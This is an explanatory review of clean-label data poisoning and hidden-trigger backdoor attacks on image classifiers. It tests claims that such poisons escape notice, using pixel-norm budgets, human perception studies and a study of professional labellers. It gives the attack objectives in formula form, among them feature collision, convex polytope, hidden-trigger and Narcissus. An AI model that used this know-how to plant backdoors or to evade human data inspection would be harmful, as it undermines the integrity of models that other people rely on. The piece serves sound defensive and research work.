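# Do "invisible" and clean-label data poisons escape notice? How the claims are tested and what the tests find

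## What clean-label poisons and hidden triggers are, and what is claimed for them

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples to change what a machine-learning model does. Each added or altered example is called a poison. Most research on data poisoning concerns image classifiers, which learn from thousands or millions of pictures, each labeled with what it shows. Anyone who can slip pictures into that collection has some influence over the model without altering it directly.

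The collections are often too large to vet properly, according to *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020). The paper cites Open Images, with about 9 million samples, and Amazon Products, with about 233 million. In both, the sources of the samples are often unknown.

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to call one particular photograph of an aeroplane a frog. If the attacker added that photograph to the training data with the label "frog", anyone who looked at it would see the mistake. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) instead altered ordinary frog pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and kept the label "frog". A network trained on fifty of these pictures along with the normal data often classified the chosen, unaltered aeroplane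 as a frog. The attack worked on 70% of the fifty aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, and on 53% of targets picked at random.

In this example, each frog is a base image, an ordinary picture that the attacker alters to make a poison. The aeroplane is the target image, the test picture that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The frogs are clean-label poisons because a human would accept their labels as correct. If the attacker also assigns a wrong label, the poison is dirty-label.

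### One target image, or a trigger

The poison frogs affect only one picture of an aeroplane, but a backdoor can affect any input. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern such as a small coloured square. The model then gives the output the attacker chose. In the earliest backdoor attack, BadNets (2017), the attacker stamped a patch onto some training pictures and changed their labels to the chosen class. The trained model behaved normally on ordinary pictures and gave that class for any picture with the patch.

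A backdoor attacker therefore has to act twice, once on the training data and again on the input at test time. The frog attacker needs no access to the test picture but must know in advance which picture it will be. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that the difference in how many images each attack targets is a convention of the literature, since an attack without a trigger could in principle target a whole set of images.

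For both kinds, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, this is the share of test pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is added.

### Feature space and training loss

Most of the attacks, and most of the tests for them, rely on two quantities inside a neural network.

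A network processes a picture in layers, and just before the output it has reduced the picture to a list of numbers called a feature vector. In InceptionV3, one of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, the list has 2,048 numbers. Feature space is the space of these vectors. Pictures of frogs normally lie together in one part of it and pictures of aeroplanes in another, so the last layer can separate them with a flat boundary. But pictures that look alike can be far apart in feature space, because a small, deliberate change to the pixels can move a picture a long way.

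The other quantity is the training loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits an example's label. It is low when the model gives the right label with confidence and high when it gives a wrong one. Training lowers the average loss over all examples in many small steps. An example's gradient is the direction and size of the adjustment it contributes to the model at a step. Examples with a high loss usually contribute larger adjustments, so a few hard examples can affect the model more than many easy ones.

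### What the attacks optimise

Feature collision, the method behind the frogs, looks for a picture that is close to the target image in feature space and close to the base image in its pixels. Write f(x) for the feature vector of a picture x, t for the target image and b for the base image. The poison is then the picture x that makes this sum smallest:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The double bars stand for distance, and β sets how strictly the poison must resemble the frog. Because the poison has the label "frog", training moves the boundary until the poison is on the frog side, and the aeroplane next to it ends up there too.

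This works best when the victim takes a ready-made network and trains only its last layer, a common form of transfer learning. In that setting, Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poison per attack. They ran 1,099 trials on a classifier for dogs and fish, each with a different target image. Every attack succeeded, and test accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. The set-up favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison.

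A single poison fails when the victim trains all the layers, because the network changes how it computes features and the poison moves back among the frogs in feature space, while the aeroplane stays where it was. The frog attack therefore used fifty poisons. It also used watermarking, which blends a faint copy of the aeroplane, at 30% opacity, into each frog before optimising it. A poison's position depends on whether the features come from a clean network or one that has already trained on the poison, which matters to anybody trying to find poisons by their features.

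Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, saw two weaknesses in feature collision. It tends to fail against a network that the attacker cannot examine, and it forces so many features to match that recognisable parts of the target appear in the poison. Their convex polytope attack demands less of each poison. Several poisons x₁, x₂ and so on surround the target in feature space, so that the target's features come close to a weighted average of theirs. The attacker minimises

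‖f(t) − Σ cⱼ f(xⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

where the weights cⱼ are not negative and add up to 1, and where no colour value in a poison may differ from its base image by more than ε. That limit is the pixel budget. The argument for the method is geometric. If a flat boundary has all the poisons on one side, then every point between them is on that side as well, and the target goes with them. To prepare for an unknown victim, the attacker sums the expression over several substitute networks. Zhu and colleagues report success rates of over 50% with 1% of the training set poisoned.

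Clean-label backdoors face a different difficulty, which Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, demonstrated first. They put a trigger only on correctly labelled pictures of the attacker's chosen class. The network could recognise those pictures without the trigger, so it had little reason to learn it. Even with a quarter of a class poisoned, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their solution was to make the pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger. In one version, the attacker looks for the picture x that maximises

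L(x, y, θ), with x within a distance ε of b

where L is the loss of a separately trained model with parameters θ, and y is the true label, which the attacker keeps. Since the natural features of the picture are now a poor guide, the victim's network relies on the trigger. With 75 such poisons among the 5,000 pictures of a class, the attack passed 50% on half of the classes.

Those poisons still contain the trigger, if only faintly. The hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keeps it out of the training data altogether. The attacker pastes the trigger patch onto a picture from some other class, giving a patched picture s, and then looks for the poison z that minimises

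‖f(z) − f(s)‖², with no colour value of z further than ε from b

Here b is an ordinary picture of the class the attacker wants the model to output. The poison resembles b in its pixels but lies near the patched picture in feature space. The network learns to connect the trigger with the chosen class even though the trigger appears in no training picture. In experiments with pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a patch covering less than 2% of the picture cut accuracy on unseen images from 98% to 40%.

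Four other attacks recur in the tests. Gradient matching, from *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), alters a small share of the training images so that their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient the target image would produce under the wrong label. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) is a clean-label backdoor. The attacker optimises its trigger using labelled training examples from the chosen class alone, and needs to poison no more than 0.05% of the training set. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warping of the whole picture as its trigger. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) uses a reduction in colour depth, with dithering to hide the bands of flat colour this would otherwise leave.

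### Four claims behind the word "stealthy"

Papers on these attacks describe them in strong terms. Shafahi and colleagues call their poison dogs and fish "visually indistinguishable from the base instance". Turner and colleagues write that label-consistent attacks "would go undetected even upon human inspection", and Saha and colleagues consider their poisoning "almost impossible to detect by manual inspection". Geiping and colleagues, slightly more cautiously, write "nearly imperceptible to humans". Nguyen and Tran describe their backdoor as "imperceptible by even sharp-eyed people". As recently as 2026, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* described its triggers as "effectively imperceptible to human inspection".

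These phrases do not all mean the same thing. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use "stealthiness" inconsistently, for "related but distinct claims". They treat stealth as an ideal that nobody can observe, because no finite set of checks covers every way of detecting a backdoor. They look instead for footprints, which are measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour, in the input, the features and the model's parameters. For clean-label poisons, the label is another place to look. "Stealthy" can then mean that the label is right, that the example looks unaltered, that it is statistically ordinary among the training data, or that the trained model shows no trace of the attack.

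The narrowest claim is that the label is correct. Turner and colleagues define an attack as label-consistent if all the poisons appear correctly labelled to a human. This definition doesn't require the images to look natural.

A picture can have the right label and still look tampered with. The watermarked frogs are correctly labelled "frog", but each has an aeroplane blended into it at 30% opacity. In their supplement, Shafahi and colleagues concede that these frogs look more disturbed than the dogs into which they had blended a bird. A person would still recognise a frog, but might well say that somebody had altered the picture. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise found that some supposedly clean-label poisons are visibly distorted. WaNet's warped pictures, by contrast, are meant to look untouched, but in training they are labelled as the attacker's chosen class, so a labeller could notice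 the wrong label without noticing the warp.

Researchers often treat a limit on pixel changes as enough to show that an example looks unaltered, and sometimes as enough to show that its label is plausible. Geiping and colleagues state that their limit makes the attack clean-label. Zeng and colleagues are more exact, listing a bounded change and a plausible label as two separate conditions for getting past human inspection. Wang and colleagues doubt that a limit on pixel changes can show that an example looks unaltered, arguing that the usual distance measures do not match human vision.

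The claim that a poison is statistically ordinary concerns numbers that viewers don't see. Saha and colleagues make this claim when they report that a statistical test on the features missed most of their poisons. The attack objectives give some reason for doubt. Feature collision works by placing a picture labelled "frog" among the aeroplanes in feature space, where a frog is unusual, and the label-consistent backdoor deliberately uses pictures that are hard to classify. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, note that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in feature space than attacks with visible ones. They conjecture that a trigger which changes few pixels needs more influential features to have the same effect.

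The last claim is that the trained model seems normal. The weak form is that accuracy on ordinary test pictures does not noticeably fall. The figures above support this, but accuracy is weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor. Nguyen and Tran make the stronger claim that their backdoors are "transparent to network inspection", meaning that someone who examines the network itself would find nothing unusual. Xu and colleagues dispute this for backdoor attacks in general. They ran 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that attacks designed to be stealthy in the input or the features still left prominent neurons tied to the backdoor.

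### Who might be looking

Which of these claims matters depends on who, if anyone, inspects the data. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a plain-language page by the University of Maryland group that devised the attack, describes an attacker who leaves a picture on the web until a scraping program collects it and an expert labels it. The labeller only has to name the object and has no original to compare it with, so a correct label may be enough for the poison to pass. Shafahi and colleagues think that even an auditor would probably pass their watermarked pictures, as long as the auditor neither knew the target image nor saw all the poisons side by side.

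To get past a curator who suspects tampering, a poisoned picture must also look unaltered. Geiping and colleagues imagine a luggage scanner whose entire training set is validated by a person. The poisons get through because they pass "cursory inspection", which leaves open whether a closer look would reveal them. An automated filter uses features, losses or pixel statistics, so a poison can evade it only by being statistically similar to clean data.

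Often nobody inspects the training data. Spam filters and malware databases take in material from unverified users, and web-scale collections are too big to read. WaNet and BppAttack even assume that the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. The victim never sees the poisoned data, so wrong labels can't give the attack away, and "imperceptible" refers to the pictures that carry the trigger at test time. The hidden-trigger backdoor instead uses training pictures that are supposed to pass inspection, but the patch that later sets off the backdoor is plainly visible.

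## Pixel budgets and what people can see within them

A program can instantly check whether a poison stays within its pixel budget. Whether people notice the change also depends on the picture, the pattern of the change and what they are looking for, so testing that requires experiments with people.

### How to measure a change to a picture

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value from 0 to 255, for a total of 3,072 values. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, which is why budgets are written as fractions with a denominator of 255.

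A norm condenses the 3,072 differences between an altered picture x and its base image b into one number. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, give the general formula:

‖x − b‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − bᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest difference counts for more and more of the sum, and in the limit nothing else counts. That limit is the ℓ∞ norm:

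‖x − b‖∞ = max |xᵢ − bᵢ|

The pixel budget ε limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, so the attacker can change every value in the picture, but none by more than ε.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which engineers use to grade image compression, restates the ℓ2 norm in decibels. Square the ℓ2 norm and divide by the number of values to get the mean squared error (MSE). Then

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

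A higher PSNR means a smaller change. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, the measures compare as follows.

| Change to the picture | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 30 dB |
| Every value moves by 16/255 | 0.063 | 3.48 | 24 dB |
| Every value moves by 25.5/255 | 0.1 | 5.54 | 20 dB |
| A 3 × 3 patch replaces what was there | up to 1 | up to 5.20 | at least 20.6 dB |

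In the first three rows, the ℓ2 norm is ε times the square root of 3,072 (about 55.4). The patch covers only 27 values, and none can change by more than 1, so its ℓ2 norm is at most the square root of 27 (about 5.2). The patch can be ten times as large as the third row's noise in the ℓ∞ norm, but it is smaller in the ℓ2 norm. The patch would appear as a small, sharp block and the noise as grain across the whole picture, and neither norm predicts which a viewer would notice first.

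An ℓ∞ budget limits the other two measures. If no value moves by more than 8/255, the ℓ2 norm cannot exceed 1.74 and the PSNR cannot fall below 30 dB. The reverse does not hold, because an attacker with only an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could turn one pixel from black to white.

Two other scores try to follow human vision more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures window by window, usually averaging the results. For each window, the version that Sen and colleagues used multiplies three fractions:

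SSIM = [(2μₓμ_b + C₁) / (μₓ² + μ_b² + C₁)] × [(2σₓσ_b + C₂) / (σₓ² + σ_b² + C₂)] × [(σₓ_b + C₃) / (σₓσ_b + C₃)]

Here μ is the average value in the window, σ is the spread of the values, σₓ_b is the covariance between the two pictures, and the C terms are small constants that keep the fractions stable. The fractions compare brightness, contrast and local structure, in that order. Identical pictures score 1. The same noise lowers the score more in a smooth window than in a textured one, because a smooth window has little shared structure to outweigh it. This fits the common experience that photographic grain is visible in a clear sky but not in grass.

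Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a neural network and measures the distance between their features, so 0 means no difference. According to *R-LPIPS* (2023), the designers of LPIPS tested it against a large collection of human judgements about pairs of images. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that it agrees with human perception better than SSIM does. However, *R-LPIPS* notes that scores built on deep features inherit neural networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes, which are small changes optimised to make a network go wrong. This is a weakness when measuring poisons, because many of them contain such changes.

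Unlike these scores, the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000 has a value below which a change is generally invisible. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, people generally cannot see a difference below 1 between two colours. They can see a difference of 1 to 2 on close examination, and one of 2 to 10 at a glance. Lightening an area of mid-grey by 4/255 gives a difference of about 1.5, and lightening it by 8/255 gives about 3. That calculation applies to flat areas of colour, while poison noise varies from pixel to pixel, so it only suggests that a limit of 8/255 doesn't guarantee invisibility.

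In *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average SSIM fell from 0.85 at a budget of 8/255 to 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, while the average LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.24 and then 0.40. The paper explicitly declines to call any of these images imperceptible, because the scores measure distortion and don't show what a person would see.

### The 2020 audit of four attacks

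In 2020, Schwarzschild and colleagues checked which pixel budgets four well-known poisoning attacks had used on CIFAR-10. The smallest limits in the original papers were 8/255 for the label-consistent backdoor, 16/255 for the hidden-trigger backdoor and 25.5/255 for convex polytope. Feature collision had no limit, only a penalty on distance from the base image. At 30% opacity, its watermark alone can change a pixel value by up to 76.5/255, more than any usual budget allows.

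Schwarzschild and colleagues printed examples of the consequences. Feature collision had made a cat unrecognisable, and convex polytope had obscured an aeroplane with noise. If nobody can recognise the cat, the poison does not meet even the narrowest claim, that the label is correct. The researchers did not ask viewers to judge a sample of images, so the audit shows that such poisons occur but not how often.

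They then ran all four attacks again with a limit of 8/255. Each success rate comes from 100 trials with randomly drawn target images, base classes and base images. The standard error of a rate p is √(p(1 − p)/100), and the standard error of a drop in success rate is the square root of the sum of the two rates' squared standard errors.

| Attack | Success in the original set-up | Success at 8/255 | Drop in points | Standard error of the drop |
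|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 7% | 85 | 3.7 |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 80% | 8 | 5.2 |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 10% | 76 | 4.6 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 59% | 10 | 6.8 |

In their 2020 draft, Schwarzschild and colleagues described every attack as "significantly diminished" at 8/255. In the version they published at a machine-learning conference in July 2021, they wrote only "diminished". Even that word is too strong for two of the four attacks, convex polytope and the hidden trigger. By the usual convention, a drop should be about twice its standard error before chance is ruled out, and the drops for these two are only about one and a half times theirs. The data are compatible with anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 18 for convex polytope, and from a gain of 3 to a loss of 23 for the hidden trigger. The drops for feature collision and the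 label-consistent backdoor easily meet the convention.

The hidden-trigger comparison is also reported inconsistently. The main text gives the original set-up's budget as 16/255. According to an appendix note, the budget was 8/255 and the success rate therefore did not change, but the table directly below the note shows the 10-point drop. Another appendix table, on swapping the trigger patches, implies an original rate of 59%. The difference between the two rates may therefore not be an effect of the budget at all.

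Convex polytope kept most of its success with less than a third of its original budget, so in that set-up it did not need the heavy noise in the printed aeroplane. Feature collision did depend on large changes, at least when the victim retrained every layer. The result for the label-consistent backdoor is harder to interpret because the audit's limit covers the trigger patch as well as the rest of the picture. A smaller budget therefore also makes the trigger fainter in the training data, which may account for part of the drop in success.

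Poisoning can still work within a limit of 8/255. Schwarzschild and colleagues went on to build a benchmark that holds every poison to that limit. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope, a later relative of convex polytope, succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim trained only the last layer of a network that the attacker knew. When the victim trained a network from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials, and none of the other five attacks reached 3%.

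Schwarzschild and colleagues took the 8/255 limit from common practice in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters at test time to mislead a trained model. They treated this limit, which did not come from tests of what people can see, as a definition of perceptual similarity.

### What people notice at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran such a test with 330 people recruited online. It used 224 × 224-pixel photographs of birds, with alterations made to mislead one of two image classifiers. Participants first saw a clean picture beside one altered at 8/255, and another clean picture beside one altered at 1/255, to show them that the task could be hard. They then viewed 50 pictures one at a time and judged whether each had been altered. These were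 ten photographs in five versions: clean, and altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

People almost always missed the smallest changes. They identified the altered pictures more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that alterations of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful attacks, although researchers commonly use that budget as a standard.

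The 80% means little without the false alarm rate, since a participant who called every picture altered would have scored 100%. Redgrave and Czajka plot the clean pictures in their graph, at ε = 0, but they don't state a false alarm rate in the text. People nearly always passed the pictures altered at 1/255, so they presumably passed most of the clean ones too. A tendency to call any picture altered is therefore unlikely to explain the high rate at 8/255.

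The design made the task easier because four out of five pictures were altered. Every participant also saw the clean version of each photograph somewhere in the series, so they could learn what a particular bird's plumage looked like without the noise.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found much lower detection rates. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, alters a picture so that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, describes something else. They showed people 50 pictures, half of them altered, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". With a pixel budget of 16/255, people identified 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged about 7%.

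These figures can be combined into d′, a measure psychologists use to separate the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two kinds of picture as the viewer experiences them, and 0 means guessing. For M-Attack-V2, d′ is roughly 1.9 at 16/255 and 0.9 at 8/255, so people could tell the pictures apart at both budgets, though with many misses.

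At the same budget of 8/255, people caught over 80% of altered pictures in one study and 27.4% in another. The studies used different attacks, pictures and proportions of altered images, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences. Neither detection rate can be taken as the visibility of 8/255 changes in general.

In their second experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the budget at 16/255 and changed only the attack. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attack methods. They picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor, M-Attack.

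Those percentages rank the methods against one another and are not detection rates. The researchers told participants that exactly half of the 40 pictures were altered and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most altered, but all 40 were altered. Since everybody had to choose 20, the four rates had to average 50%, however visible the changes were. The ranking is still informative, because people chose pictures from one method almost three times as often as pictures from another with the same budget.

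Part of the reason is that some methods use more of the budget than others. Zhao and colleagues list each method's ℓ2 norm, scaled for picture size so that changing every value by the maximum of 16/255 would give 0.063. The norm is 0.060 for SSA-CWA and 0.057 for AnyAttack, both close to the maximum, compared with 0.044 for M-Attack-V2 and 0.036 for M-Attack. People picked SSA-CWA and AnyAttack most often. But they picked AnyAttack far more often than SSA-CWA, even though its norm is slightly smaller, so the pattern of the noise must matter as well as its amount.

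The results also depend on how carefully participants look, because those who click through without looking will make any attack seem invisible. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human tests of adversarial images, mixes six attention checks into the task and excludes anyone who fails two or more. It also replaces the yes-or-no question with a five-point confidence scale. Neither Redgrave and Czajka nor Zhao and colleagues describe attention checks in their surveys. Inattention would mostly lower detection rates, so their figures could understate what a careful viewer would catch.

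### From test images to poisons

Both surveys concern pictures that an attacker alters at test time. A viewer can't tell whether a picture is meant for training or testing, so the results should carry over to poisons whose alterations look similar. There is good reason to expect this similarity for some attacks, because the alterations are computed in similar ways. The label-consistent backdoor alters a correctly labelled picture to raise a classifier's loss on it, which is also the usual way to make the kind of adversarial picture that Redgrave and Czajka showed people. Feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor work much like M-Attack-V2, which moves a picture's features towards those of another chosen picture within a pixel budget.

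Zhao and colleagues observe that when their attack succeeds, the noise tends to contain clearer shapes from the chosen picture. Feature collision has the same side effect. The outline of an aeroplane in a frog picture gives a viewer a better clue to tampering than grain does.

Noise that protects photographs from image generators is closer to an actual poison because it alters training data. People can add it to their own pictures so that anyone who later trains a generator on them gets poor results. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes one such method and a test in which volunteers tried to identify the altered image. They succeeded 35% of the time at 4/255, which the paper describes as chance level, and 60.8% of the time at 8/255, where volunteers differed widely in whether they could see the change. By contrast, Redgrave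 and Czajka's participants spotted most altered birds at 4/255, which is another sign that the pixel budget alone does not determine visibility.

A curator checking a real training set works under different conditions. Most poisoning experiments use CIFAR-10 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, which a curator would have to enlarge to see at all, while the bird pictures had 49 times as many pixels. A curator also has no clean version for comparison, no examples of what to look for, and usually no reason to expect alterations.

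The curator's task is harder still because poisons are rare. Suppose a training set of 50,000 pictures contains 500 poisons, and an inspector performs exactly as well as the people who judged M-Attack-V2 at 8/255. The inspector would flag about 137 poisons and about 3,400 clean pictures, so one flagged picture in 26 would be a poison. At 16/255, the inspector would flag 210 poisons and about 990 clean pictures, or roughly one poison in six. These are illustrations, not measurements, but they show why a detection rate from a test in which half the pictures are altered overstates how well an inspector would do on real data.

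### Why equal norms can look different

Doubts about pixel norms are older than most of the attacks in this field. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traced the use of the ℓ∞ norm to the argument that digital sensors record colour in steps, so they would not register a change smaller than one step. The paper called the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice" and noted that the number of changed pixels matters to human observers as well as the largest change.

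By 2019, researchers habitually used pixel norms to measure the changes made in adversarial attacks. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on these attacks, and 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

A 2018 experiment by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter had already raised some doubts. According to Sen and colleagues, it showed that people may name different things when they see two altered thumbnails that are equally far from the original, whether distance is measured by the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm or the number of changed values. But the experiment tested when people misidentify a picture, and they usually notice an alteration long before that point.

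Sen and colleagues measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, pressed a key to strengthen an alteration step by step, and stopped when they first saw a difference. They could go back to the original at any point. Some trials contained a sudden, obvious change to check that participants were paying attention. Of 68 participants, 26 failed at least one check, and the researchers analysed the results of the remaining 42.

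One comparison tests every pixel norm at once. It changed 288 red values in a cat picture, all by the same amount, with the values either scattered at random or placed around the cat's eyes. When s values each change by an amount a, the p-norm of the alteration is a·s^(1/p). Since s was the same in both conditions, people would notice both alterations at the same amount if visibility depended only on a p-norm, whatever the value of p. The median amount participants needed to notice the change was 62 for the scattered values and 37 for those around the eyes. If the two alterations were equally visible, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments.

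In their results for the panda image, people noticed a change to a block of 101 × 101 pixels at a median of only 6/255, which is within the supposedly safe budget of 8/255. For 288 scattered red values, the median was 57.5/255. On the cat image, a block of 8 × 12 pixels had to change by 35/255 before people noticed, and the larger block by 12/255. The ℓ∞ norm doesn't capture these differences because it ignores the size of the changed area.

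The ℓ2 norm takes area into account but still fails to predict what people notice. Using the macaw picture, Sen and colleagues compared noise from a standard adversarial attack with a uniform alteration that moved every value towards the middle of the range. People noticed the adversarial noise at about a quarter of the ℓ2 norm at which they noticed the uniform alteration, with root-mean-square changes of about 2/255 and 8.5/255 per value. The noise in poisons resembles adversarial noise more than it resembles the uniform alteration, so this result supports Redgrave and Czajka's finding that people can see changes within small budgets when they know what to look for.

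SSIM did not match the human judgements either, nor did distances in the last hidden layer of a neural network. For the macaw, people first noticed adversarial noise at a network distance over seven times the distance at which they first noticed scattered red dots. Such a gap is expected because adversarial noise is designed to disturb the network, and it means that any score that depends on network features may be misleading. Sen and colleagues didn't test LPIPS itself. Of the measures they did test, the pixel norm with p = 3 fit best, but even that left a lot of variation. They acknowledge that their participants could consult the original picture, which an inspector in practice may not have.

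Some changes are large by any pixel norm but hardly visible. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which changes many pixels a lot because every edge in the picture moves. WaNet's warping trigger relies on the same effect, so a pixel budget would describe it poorly.

Placement can have an even stronger effect. *IAP* (2025) describes a test-time attack that places and adjusts an altered patch based on what people are likely to notice. In its user study, 28 people with a background in machine learning each compared 20 clean pictures with altered versions. They correctly identified the altered picture 4.2% of the time for this attack and 94.5% of the time for an older patch attack. The 4.2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two pictures because participants could also answer that both looked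 clean.

### What norms are still good for

Researchers still use norms despite these criticisms, largely because they are practical. To make a poison, an attacker may adjust a picture thousands of times and must check after each step that it is still close to the base image. Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed the convex polytope attack up to 4,000 such steps. With an ℓ∞ budget, the check takes one line of code, which resets any value beyond the limit to the limit. Anyone who repeats the experiment gets the same answer, without having to recruit viewers or control their screens.

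*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) instead asks a person to pick the best-looking candidates at each round. People's choices sometimes differed from a ranking by the sum of the absolute changes, the norm with p = 1. The method needed only a few rounds to find an adversarial image, so human judgement is feasible for a single attack. However, a benchmark with six attacks and 100 trials for each would need a great many judgements, and new ones for every later attack.

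A small ℓ∞ budget is better evidence that a poison's label is still right than that the poison looks untouched. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compared handwritten digits under several norms. Under the ℓ2 norm, a 4 can be closer to a 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. Pairs of different digits that were close under other norms were nearly as far apart as possible under the ℓ∞ norm, because a stroke found in only one of the digits makes some pixels black in one image and white in the other. An attacker with a small ℓ∞ budget can't add or remove such a stroke.

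Schwarzschild and colleagues say they use a common budget to make the comparison fair. The original convex polytope paper had put an ℓ∞ limit on its own attack but compared it with a version of feature collision that had only a penalty on distance. When the audit reproduced the original set-ups, feature collision looked slightly stronger. Convex polytope was much stronger when both attacks had to stay within 8/255.

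## Human inspection of poisoned data

In the surveys of altered birds and other test-time pictures, people often saw changes of 8/255 or 16/255 when they were looking for them. But a labeller inspecting a training set sees hundreds of pictures, most of them clean, and has to check the labels as well. Some researchers have therefore shown people actual poisons, either to test how well inspection works or to support a claim that their own attack is invisible.

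### Forty-eight professional labellers

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, set out to test the common belief that human inspection is the last line of defence against poisoning. Four of the six authors had also worked on Narcissus. They tried 16 attacks of three kinds:

- One attack changed only labels, giving each poison a random wrong one.
- Ten attacks changed both the picture and its label. They included BadNets, with its visible patch, and WaNet, with its slight warping.
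- Five attacks changed only the picture and kept the correct label. These were the label-consistent backdoor, the hidden-trigger backdoor and three versions of Narcissus. One version spread noise over the whole picture with a budget of 16/255, another confined the noise to a fixed shape, and another used only smooth, gradual changes.

For each attack, the researchers made a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. Three labellers inspected each set. The 48 labellers came from three data-labelling companies, and each inspected only one set so that they couldn't apply what they had learned from another attack. A web page showed the labeller a picture and its label, but not the original picture, and the labeller decided whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

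The labellers caught 91.67% of the poisons that had only a wrong label, 89.2% of those in which both the picture and the label had changed, and less than 14% of those in which only the picture had changed. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures.

The table converts these rates into counts for a set of 100 poisons and 900 clean pictures. Zeng and colleagues give one false alarm rate for all the attacks together, so every row has the same number of flagged clean pictures.

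| What the attack changed | Poisons flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Share of flags that were right | Poisons among the pictures that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 92 | 82 | 53% | 1.0% |
| Picture and label | 89 | 82 | 52% | 1.3% |
| Picture only | 14 | 82 | 15% | 9.5% |

When the poisoning changed only the picture, roughly one in seven of the images people flagged was poisoned. Inspection barely cleaned the data, lowering the share of poisons from 10% to 9.5%.

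A real attacker could use far fewer poisons. Narcissus works with 0.05% of the training set poisoned, which is 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Labellers with the same error rates would flag three or four of those 25, along with more than 4,500 clean pictures.

### How well the labellers could tell poisons from clean pictures

The labellers' error rates also yield a d′, the measure of how well people can tell two kinds of picture apart. The calculation assumes that a viewer's suspicion follows one bell curve for clean pictures and another of the same width for poisons, and that the viewer flags pictures above a personal threshold. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of poisons flagged, and the false alarm rate F:

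d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For the attacks that changed only the picture, H is about 0.14 and F is 0.0913. This gives

d′ = z(0.14) − z(0.0913) = −1.08 − (−1.33) ≈ 0.25

The same calculation gives about 2.7 for wrong labels alone and 2.6 for attacks that changed both the picture and the label.

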